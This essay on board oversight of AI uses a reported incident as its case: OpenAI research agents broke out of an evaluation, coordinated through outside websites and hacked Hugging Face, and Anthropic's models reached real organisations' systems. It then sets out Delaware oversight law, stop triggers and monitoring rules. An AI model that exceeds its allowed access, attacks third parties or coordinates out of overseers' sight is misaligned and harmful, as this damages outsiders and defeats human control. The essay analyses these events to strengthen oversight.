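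The third failure was that OpenAI monitored internal research less closely than its products. It already had software that looked for signs of misbehavior in models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI used this software on most internal coding agents and many training runs, but not on these evaluations. It removed safeguards that block or discourage hacking because it needed to measure a model's full ability, but that doesn't explain the missing monitoring, since software that only reads a model's reasoning need not affect its score.

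OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be too optimistic, since the company made the estimate after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had left the evaluation running after receiving one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in.

### Criticism from outside

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was conciliatory at first. FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. By July 25 he was asking for more, including the release of the details and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. In August he told Fortune (2026) that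 analyzing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he did not understand why leading laboratories failed to do it. OpenAI has largely accepted the point about monitoring, but it gave the agents' transcripts to selected outside researchers instead of publishing them in full.

Safety researchers asked whether OpenAI had broken its own rule for stopping. Under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, if a model reaches a "critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026), several researchers said the research model appeared to have reached that level. One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold refers to flaws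 "of all severity levels" and the flaws used here might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It stopped work on the model and later paused some training of its newest models, but it did not say whether the threshold had required this, and a stop rule is hard to enforce if the company that wrote it need not say whether it applies.

Members of Congress focused on OpenAI's decisions in June and July. In a July 31 letter, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, objected that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after both the June 27 and July 5 warnings. He is right about June, but in July the company did intervene and then restarted too soon.

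Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. He called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once researchers knew their agents had gone rogue (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI's account does not show that anyone knowingly let the attack on Hugging Face continue. Hawley's criticism applies better to the July 7 restart, because staff knew by then that the agents' environment had failed to contain a serious intrusion. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

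Critics also doubted how much outsiders could check. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to study the agents' behavior. The groups counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Casar says the review period began on June 26. Either way, the review left out the warning in May and the response on July 19, so it can confirm little about OpenAI's management. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had limited the data and when it had first told its board's safety committee about the breaches.

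*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier incident in which, according to independent researchers, OpenAI agents used a little-visited German wiki as a message board for about two months. The activity stopped abruptly after visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI, and they inferred that staff had found out and intervened. Senator Blumenthal's office understood the researchers to mean that OpenAI knew by June. If that is right, people at the company had seen agents coordinate on an outside website before or around the time that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had learned of it. It said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting them.

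### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to check its own evaluations. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, as soon as it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by July 24 and tried to notify the organizations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the unauthorized access.

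Anthropic argues that its case differs from OpenAI's. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, Claude had internet access even though it had been told it didn't, so it mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That fairly describes most of what happened, but one older model recognized that its target was real and continued anyway.

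Anthropic stopped its evaluations on a suspicion, and OpenAI's responders could have done the same on June 27. But Anthropic was far slower to detect its breaches, the earliest of which dated from April. They were rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. A random check of 1% of those runs would have had about a 94% chance of missing all six.

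## Setting up board oversight

The people at OpenAI who restarted the evaluations on July 7 did not know about warnings their colleagues had seen. Directors are even further from the work. They meet a few times a year, rarely know the technology in detail, and get most of their information from the managers they supervise, so they will hardly ever catch a runaway agent themselves. Their job is to decide which AI uses need the board's attention and who is accountable for them, and to make sure that bad news reaches the board even when managers would rather withhold it.

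### The legal minimum in Delaware

Most large American companies have their legal home in Delaware, so its courts largely set the minimum that the law expects of directors. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company. In a "Caremark claim", shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf. The Delaware judge Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, gives two tests, and shareholders need to meet only one:

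- The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- The directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so did not learn of problems that needed their attention.

Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. Courts used to dismiss almost all of these claims before hearing any evidence.

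The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee a company's risks. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company's managers dealt with food safety, but the board had no committee for it, did not discuss it regularly, and did not require managers to report on it. Managers received worrying test results but passed on only the favorable news. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court held this did not show that the board itself had monitored food safety. Directors must at least try to set up a system for reporting "mission critical" risks to the board.

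Caremark claims almost never go to trial, but *Marchand* did in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about how the company reported dangers had surprised the court.

### Two rulings on Boeing

Zurn ruled on Boeing twice, once before and once after the company rebuilt its board's safety oversight, which makes the two cases unusually easy to compare.

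The 2021 case followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, automatic software had pushed the plane's nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor. At this stage of a lawsuit the judge generally takes the shareholders' account as true. They alleged that when the board approved the new plane in 2011, no director asked whether its larger engines affected safety. Employees could take concerns to an internal review board, which had no link to the directors. Management first wrote to the board about the first crash a week after it happened, and the directors' first call about it was optional. In February 2019, weeks before the second crash, the directors decided to delay an investigation.

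Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed under both tests. The case ended in a settlement that brought Boeing $237.5 million and required it to reform its board.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers repairing rivets had removed four bolts and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13, 2026.

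| | Before the crashes (2021 ruling) | Before the door plug blowout (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 346 deaths | Eight minor injuries |
| Committee for airplane safety | None until April 2019 | A dedicated committee of independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Safety on the board's agenda | Not a regular item | Every meeting |
| Reports from management | When management chose, and mostly favorable | Several regular kinds, with serious incidents due within 24 hours where practicable |
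| Employees' safety concerns | No route to the board | Regular updates on a confidential reporting program |
| Result | Claim proceeded, then settled | Claim dismissed |

By 2026 the shareholders could no longer argue that Boeing's board had no reporting system, so they had to show that the directors had knowingly ignored its warnings. They filled 95 pages with extracts from reports to the board and called nearly all of them red flags. The judge agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." A warning counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors, makes the need to act obvious, and concerns the kind of failure that later happened. The ruling should reassure directors who worry that asking for more bad news will make them easier to sue.

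The most debatable part of the ruling concerns workers who wrongly certified that they had completed manufacturing steps. Reports to the board showed that this problem held steady from 2021 to 2023. The judge did not treat it as a red flag, because management was studying the causes and retraining staff. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think this is more lenient than other recent decisions. They contrast it with a 2025 case in which Regions Bank's directors took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they planned how to replace the revenue, and the court let the claim go ahead. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, say the Boeing decision applies settled law, but their firm represented Boeing.

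If a company knew its AI agent was breaking the law but left the agent running until the company found another source of income, it would resemble Regions Bank more than Boeing.

### No court has yet ruled on oversight of AI

No Delaware court appears to have decided a Caremark claim about AI risk. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May 2026 that none had, and *Operational AI Washing*, published in Law360 by attorneys at the law firm Akerman, described much the same position in June.

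Shareholders have started to sue company leaders over AI, though not over loss of control. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) describes a suit filed in federal court in California on November 11 against 13 directors and officers of Google's parent company. The suit accuses them of training AI on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a similar suit against Apple's leaders.

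A claim about a runaway agent would probably be harder to win. Delaware judges distinguish legal risk, where directors have no right to let the company break the law, from business risk, where courts defer to the directors' judgment. As Zurn notes, no Delaware case has imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. Lawsuits over cybersecurity are the nearest comparison, and they have gone badly for shareholders. In a case about Marriott, the court refused to treat reports of weak security at Starwood, a hotel group Marriott had bought, as red flags. If an agent emptied its own company's bank account, directors could call that a business risk. That would be harder to argue if the agent had broken into another company's systems or violated a safety regulation, especially if it had done so before.

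The damage an uncontrolled AI system could do to the company and other people is therefore a stronger reason for directors to oversee AI than the fear of being sued.

### What the board puts in place

Board oversight begins with a list of the AI uses that could do severe harm. Management can draft it, but the board should decide what "severe" means in money, injuries or hours of lost service. One way to test each system is to ask what it could do with its permissions if nobody noticed a problem from Friday evening until Monday morning. An agent that can pay suppliers or adjust the controls of a chemical plant will stay on the list, but a chatbot that gives out opening hours won't. The list should also cover internal tests, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from, and systems that nobody uses anymore, like Knight Capital's old code.

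The board then assigns the list to a committee and writes that responsibility into the committee's charter. A general responsibility for "risk" is not enough. Boeing's audit committee had that responsibility before the crashes, but no charter mentioned airplane safety, and the committee spent its time on production rates, suppliers and cash. According to the 2021 complaint, the committee never mentioned the word "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the plane's development until regulators grounded it in 2019. A charter for AI should let the committee question anyone who works on a listed system, hire its own experts at the company's expense, and order management to stop a system.

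Each system on the list should have one executive who answers to the committee for it. Officers, like directors, can be liable under Delaware law for failures of oversight in their own area. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a court's decision to let claims proceed against a drug company's chief executive and chief scientific officer. It helps if the responsible executive's bonus does not depend on the system's revenue, since that executive would be the one to recommend switching it off.

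The committee also decides what managers must report to it and when. Most information can wait for a quarterly report, but the board should define in advance what is urgent, so that managers do not have to decide during an incident whether to report it. The board might require a call within 24 hours whenever an agent enters another organization's systems or acts outside its authority for more than an hour. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* suggests similar triggers, including any use of AI for a purpose that the board has ruled out.

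Board oversight still depends on what managers are willing to report. Two weeks after the first 737 MAX crash, The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the plane's new software. Boeing's chief executive told the directors that the article was "categorically false", and they had no safety information of their own to check his claim against. A board needs at least one source of information that management does not control. Internal auditors can report directly to the committee, the committee can hire its own outside tester, and employees can have a way to reach a director without going through their boss. The committee should meet these people without managers present.

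Finally, somebody has to record what the directors asked, what management promised to do and by when, and whether management did it. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends such a record because it can protect directors in court. It is at least as useful for catching promises that management has dropped without telling the board. Shareholders can often obtain these documents, so a record full of unanswered warnings would help those who sue the directors.

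### Which committee should do it

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Every director hears the same thing, and the board can act at once | Little time for any one subject |
| Audit committee | Already works with auditors and meets often | Financial reporting tends to crowd out everything else |
| Risk committee | Used to setting limits and checking whether the company keeps to them | Many companies outside finance have none |
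| Dedicated safety committee | Has the time, and can recruit directors with technical knowledge | Costs more, and other directors may stop paying attention |

CLS Blue Sky Blog argues for dividing AI oversight among existing committees, with the risk committee handling controls, the audit committee handling assurance and disclosure, and another committee handling the effects on staff. This makes sense for AI in general, which affects nearly everything a company does. It works less well for loss of control, because a warning may mean little until someone connects it with another, as with the early signs at OpenAI.

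For most companies that only use AI, the simplest choice is to give oversight to the risk committee, or to the audit committee if there is no risk committee, with a new charter and a fixed place for AI on its agenda. A dedicated committee is worth the expense at any developer of advanced models, and at other companies when a failure could kill people or bring down the company. Boeing's dedicated committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, more than an audit committee could easily add to its other work. Either way, the full board should hear about AI oversight at every meeting, even if only for ten minutes.

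### A one-page quarterly report

The report below is for an invented insurance company. It fits on a page, unlike the briefing paper that TSB's board received.

AI control report to the risk committee, third quarter. Answerable executive: chief operating officer.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Board's limit | Explanation and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems on the severe-harm list | 12 | 14 | Committee approves each addition | The claims team added one without approval. It is off until the committee decides |
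| Times a system exceeded its authority | 6 | 9 | None costing over $50,000 | The costliest was $38,000 in duplicate payments |
| Longest time to contain | 4 hours | 31 hours | 1 hour | Detection took 30 hours. New payment monitor due November 15 |
| Stop drills passed | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | All | The pricing agent kept running under a second login. Retest on October 20 |
| Hours the work can continue without AI | 48 | 20 | At least 24 | Two experienced claims handlers left. Hiring replacements |
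| Concerns staff took directly to the committee | 1 | 3 | No limit | Internal audit is examining all three |
| Overdue actions | 0 | 2 | None | The executive will explain both in person |

Internal audit adds a comment, which management may not edit: "The rise in incidents may partly reflect better detection. We repeated the failed stop drill and got the same result."

Decision needed: may the payments agent keep paying suppliers without human approval until the new monitor works?

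The third row should worry the committee most. Nine small incidents could pass for routine problems, but with a figure of 31 hours, the company was lucky that the faulty agent only paid some bills twice. The request for a decision is included because a committee that only receives information tends to accept it without acting. Some figures are ambiguous, and the committee should say so. For instance, more concerns from staff may mean that conditions have worsened or that people have begun to trust the reporting channel.

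### What the oversight bodies at AI developers can veto

The leading developers have internal bodies that review dangerous models. The table is based on what the companies had made public by the end of 2025, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
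| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI staff | Nothing by itself. It recommends safeguards, and management decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | The release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic | No release directly. It elects some directors, and in time a majority |
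| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Executives and senior staff | General release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities, until they accept the case that it is safe |
| Microsoft's executives for AI governance | Executives | Deployment of a model with high-risk capabilities |

Few of these bodies are both independent and able to stop a particular model. At Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the people with a veto work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but they can act only through the directors they choose, which is too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal position. It gained its explicit power to halt releases in October 2025, under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring.

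Internal tests also need the committee's attention, at least when a model runs without its usual safeguards. A veto over releases would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model responsible for most of it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

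The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, one of the outside groups that had studied the July attack, was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

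Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including details that could help an attacker, and working on safety does not entitle anyone to disclose them. But the effect on the remaining staff is much the same either way. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less to outside evaluators, and perhaps less to directors.

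A board can reduce this problem in advance by writing down what staff may tell an outside evaluator and whom they can ask when in doubt. It can also require its safety committee, with the committee's own lawyer, to review any plan to dismiss someone who works on safety or has recently raised a concern. This review would delay some justified dismissals, but it would also give the company a better answer when people ask whether a dismissal was retaliation.

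### Whether oversight reduces harm

The best evidence comes from banking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored more than 70 large U.S. bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive who was well paid relative to the chief executive, and if its board's risk committee met often and included directors with banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses, and better profits and share returns during it.

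That doesn't prove that risk officers prevented the losses. A cautious chief executive may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, so the executive's caution could explain the lower losses. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher score in one year tended to be followed by lower risk. This makes it less likely that the losses determined the scores, but a change of leadership could still have affected both. Banks had decades of data on bad loans, and no company has comparable data on AI agents.

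Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues found in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (2016) that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach than companies without one. Recently formed committees accounted for most of this difference, and the link weakened as committees became established. Companies may create a committee because they already expect attacks, or a new committee may uncover or disclose breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The study could count only reported breaches, so it cannot separate these explanations. A board that sets up AI oversight should expect the number of known incidents to rise at first, and should not punish the executive who reports them.

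Board oversight can't be expected to prevent every failure. Boeing's reformed board had expert directors, frequent meetings and detailed reports, yet a jet still left the factory without four bolts. Nobody knows how many other failures the reforms prevented. The 2026 ruling established only that shareholders had not shown bad faith by the board, which is a much lower standard than showing that its oversight worked.

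### The objection that oversight becomes paperwork

Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, calls oversight that exists mainly on paper "vibe governance." In her description, quoted by CLS Blue Sky Blog, a company has a policy, a framework, a training course and a new tool, and everyone feels reassured.

Surveys collected in the same article suggest that this is common. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of large public companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. But only 27% of boards had written AI into a committee's charter in a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, and 26% discussed AI at every meeting in a 2026 survey by Protiviti and BoardProspects. Two-thirds of directors told the accounting firm EY that their boards knew too little about AI. These surveys cover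 different groups, so the 83% and 27% figures are only roughly comparable, and some of the people who wrote the article advise boards on AI for a living. Still, it is much easier for a company to add a paragraph about AI to its annual filing than to change how its board works.

More reporting can make the problem worse. Each report takes time engineers could spend on the systems, and directors may ask fewer questions once they see a green box on a chart. In two successive years, Boeing reported that it was addressing wrongly certified work through root-cause analysis, new training and better communication, but the problem stayed the same. These efforts satisfied the court, but a more demanding board might have asked in the second year why none of them was working.

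The objection is a good argument for fewer reports and more tests. A timed stop drill shows whether an agent stops, while a policy, a completed training course or a signed assurance shows only that people did some work. At its next meeting, a committee could pick one system from its list without warning and ask to see the results of its last drill. If there has never been a drill, the directors will learn that the company has no drill results showing it can stop that system.

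## Deciding when to stop a system and who may stop it

A drill can show that a stop works, but in a real incident somebody has to decide to use it, often at night and before anyone understands what is wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff faced that decision on June 27 and let the evaluation run. A company can settle much of the decision in advance by working out how much damage each system could do in a minute, setting conditions under which the system stops by itself, agreeing on a rule for doubtful alarms, and naming the people who may act on them.

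### The AI inventory

All of this depends on knowing which AI systems the company has. The board's list covers only those that could do severe harm, so executives need a fuller inventory. Duffus and May (2026) write in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* that many banks cannot produce a current one, but they don't say how many. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks.

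Each entry should name the system's owner and state its permissions, the fastest rate at which it could do damage, and whether the company could undo its actions. Part of the inventory for an invented retailer might look like this:

| System | Owner | What it may do | Fastest rate of damage | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Head of procurement | Order goods from approved suppliers, up to $500 an order | $20,000 a minute | Yes, until the supplier ships |
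| Customer email agent | Head of customer service | Write to any customer | 200 wrong messages a minute | No. It can only send corrections |
| Database agent | Head of IT | Change and delete live records | Every customer record within minutes | Only back to the last backup |
| Meeting summarizer | Office manager | Read calendars and write notes | Almost none | Yes |

The damage column should record the most damage that the agent's permissions and speed would allow. If the ordering system would accept 40 orders a minute at $500 each, the figure for the purchasing agent should be $20,000 a minute. A manager who filled in the column from experience would write $500 a minute, because in normal use the agent might place only one order a minute at its busiest. An engineer should read the permissions from the agent's actual credentials, since the original project proposal may describe a much narrower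 system.

Most chances to undo an action expire. The retailer can cancel an order until the supplier ships it, and can restore a deleted record until newer backups replace the one that contains it. The entry should give the deadline for undoing the action, because an error that is easy to reverse on the first day may be permanent by the third.

An inventory goes out of date as soon as somebody connects a new agent. The simplest way to keep it current is to refuse credentials to any system that isn't listed. That won't catch a supplier changing the AI inside software the company already uses, so Duffus and May suggest contracts that require suppliers to tell the company when they change the model.

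### Calculating the damage

The loss from a runaway system is roughly its rate of damage multiplied by the time it takes to contain it. The retailer's purchasing agent can place 40 orders a minute at $500 each, or $20,000 a minute. If staff need 30 minutes to detect the problem, 20 to decide whether to stop the agent and 10 to stop it, the agent can spend $1.2 million.

An automatic cap of $100,000 would halt the same agent after five minutes, 25 minutes before anyone noticed. If staff did everything twice as fast, the company would still lose $600,000, six times the cap. The cap is also cheaper than better monitoring or a larger night shift, since the payment system only has to keep a running total.

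The cap has to be high enough not to block ordinary orders. The agent spends $30,000 in its busiest hour, when it places one order a minute, so a cap of $100,000 an hour would seldom interfere. But an agent that spent $99,000 every hour would never reach the cap, and it would spend about $6.1 million between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. The company needs a second cap on daily or weekly spending to catch a slower loss.

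The calculation assumes that damage accumulates at a steady rate, which is not always realistic. Suppose the agent can start copies of itself and the number of agents doubles every ten minutes. The first ten minutes cost $200,000, the next ten $400,000, and the full hour $12.6 million, about half of it in the last ten minutes. When damage grows like this, stopping slightly earlier saves far more than it would at a steady rate. Executives should find out whether an agent can start others before relying on the figure in the inventory.

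The formula is also little use for a single catastrophic action. The database agent could delete the retailer's customer records with one command, and the deletion would be finished before anyone detected it. For such actions, the company should require a person's approval beforehand or remove the agent's permission to take them.

Some damage is hard to measure in dollars. The retailer can instead count wrong messages or exposed records, and use those counts to compare systems and set a limit for each.

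### Choosing triggers

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that stops a system or requires someone to decide whether to stop it. Four kinds cover most of what a company needs:

| Trigger | Example for the purchasing agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $100,000 in an hour | Automatic stop |
| Rate | More than five orders a minute | Automatic slowdown, and an alert to a person |
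| Forbidden action | It tries to add a supplier or change its own permissions | Automatic stop |
| Lost monitoring | No record of its activity for two minutes | Automatic stop |

Whether a trigger should act automatically depends first on how much time people would have to respond. If the retailer can tolerate a loss of $100,000 and the agent can spend $20,000 a minute, someone has to notice, decide and act within five minutes, which no on-call team can promise to do at three in the morning. If the agent would need a full working day to lose $100,000, a person has time to investigate before deciding whether to stop it.

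Automatic stops also suit conditions that software can measure reliably. Software can add up spending almost without error, but judging whether an email to a customer is misleading is much harder, and an automatic stop based on that judgment would often be wrong. The retailer might instead have the software hold a doubtful email for review while the agent continues its other work.

A trigger based on how fast a system acts needs some tolerance, because an unusual rate often has an innocent cause. An AI purchasing agent may place ten orders a minute before a holiday because customers are buying more. Slowing it to its normal pace while somebody checks limits any damage and keeps the shelves stocked.

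Attempts at forbidden actions should count even when another control blocks them. If an agent tries to change its own permissions and fails, its instructions do not reliably restrain it, and its next attempt may succeed. OpenAI is drawing up a list of such actions after the July break-in, with a required response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and attempts to defeat another company's security.

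Lost monitoring is the easiest trigger to forget because nothing visibly goes wrong. If the activity log stops, the agent may be working normally or causing harm that nobody can see. For a system that can do severe damage, the company should assume the worse case and stop the agent until the log returns. Every failure of the monitoring software will then stop the agent too, so the company has to make that software more reliable.

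### A rule for uncertain alarms

Many alarms leave room for doubt. Suppose responders can pause a system at once or leave it running while they investigate. A pause costs the same whether the alarm is real or false. Leaving the system running costs nothing if the alarm is false, but allows further harm if it is real. On average, pausing is therefore the cheaper choice when

probability that the alarm is real × harm avoided by pausing > cost of pausing.

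If a pause would cost $200,000 and could avoid $20 million of harm, it is justified once the probability of that harm reaches 1%, because 1% of $20 million is $200,000. Responders who are 98% sure the alarm is false should still pause the system. Many people would find this excessive, which is a good reason to agree on the rule before there is an alarm.

The "harm avoided" includes only what a pause can still prevent. If the purchasing agent has already spent $600,000 when the alarm sounds, and could spend another $400,000 during the 20 minutes responders need to investigate, the figure to use is $400,000.

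| Decision | Cost of pausing | Harm avoided | Pause if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent that could do very large damage | $200,000 | $20 million | 1% |
| Pause the purchasing agent for 20 minutes | $2,000 | $400,000 | 0.5% |
| Pause an online shop's checkout agent on its busiest day | $200,000 | $300,000 | 67% |

The second row shows that even a very weak suspicion can justify a short pause. Responders can pause the system for 20 minutes and then decide again with better information, rather than ignore the alarm or shut the system down for a week. In the third row's case, they should usually investigate first or stop only the part of the system that raised the alarm.

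### What the rule leaves out

Responders in the middle of an incident cannot tell whether the probability of danger is 0.5% or 2%, and any figure they give will be partly a guess. This matters less when the threshold for stopping the system is low, because responders then mainly need to judge whether they can rule out the danger. If they cannot, the probability is almost certainly above 1%.

Repeated false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the $200,000 pause happens every week and one alarm in a hundred is real. Over about two years, the company spends $20 million on pauses to avoid $20 million of harm, so it only breaks even. In practice it probably does worse, because staff who have sat through 60 false alarms may ignore a real one. A more accurate alarm or a cheaper pause would help. Halving the cost of each pause would save $10 million over the two years without weakening the protection.

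Companies are also likely to underestimate harm to outsiders. OpenAI reported that the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, so an estimate of harm based only on those would have been close to zero while agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Companies should count harm to other people in full, whether or not they expect to pay for it.

The rule treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain small loss. A large bank that makes hundreds of such decisions can follow it, since its good and bad luck will roughly even out. A company with $15 million in reserves cannot survive a single $20 million loss, so it should pause the system at lower probabilities than the rule gives.

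The person who decides may not share the company's interests either. Everyone can see the harm from a false stop and who ordered it, but if a justified stop prevents a disaster, nobody can be sure the disaster would have happened. An employee who thinks mainly about the next performance review will therefore wait longer than the company should want.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue an activity. Under the rule, which the company described on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring software pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

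This is close to what the pause rule recommends when the possible harm is very large. Nobody has to estimate a probability, and a team that runs out of time to decide should pause. Under this rule, the responders' uncertainty on July 19 about the source of the alert would have been a reason to pause.

The monitoring behind the rule at first covered only models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and only when they could use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. An older or weaker model that isn't monitored could still do damage, though probably less.

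A fast agent can do a lot in half an hour. In the July attack, agents had shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after first extracting confidential data. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring finds something concerning, so an hour could pass before a pause. The rule suits activity that builds up over hours or days, but OpenAI would need automatic stops for anything faster.

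The public description doesn't specify what happens if the three teams disagree. The research team will often have the most to lose from a pause, and "expected to pause" is weaker than "must". OpenAI's technical report says paged responders have the option to end an experiment, which helps if any one of them may do so alone. It also says the company is building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page within a short period.

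The rule had been public for about a month when another agent reached the internet from a training environment. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to September 20. It also reports that a kill switch failed, a problem that a deadline for deciding to stop a system cannot fix.

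OpenAI has since automated more of the process. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output in its research environment within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The monitoring software can now alert staff or pause a job itself, depending on the risk, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). For the most serious alerts, an automatic pause could remove the half hour of deliberation.

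These precautions require extra computing power and delay development. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

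But failing to stop is expensive too. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even ignoring all other harm, a company could justify a $200,000 pause that had a 5% chance of avoiding a $4 million bill, or about a 1.3% chance of avoiding a $15 million one.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. This would shift the burden of proof further, since researchers would have to justify carrying on even if no alarm had sounded. OpenAI describes the most rigorous version as an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

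### Piper Alpha: waiting for someone else to decide

The destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea shows what can happen when people can stop a system but are unsure whether they are allowed to. On July 6, 1988, a gas leak led to explosions and fires that killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen reconstructed what happened, mostly from the testimony of survivors and witnesses.

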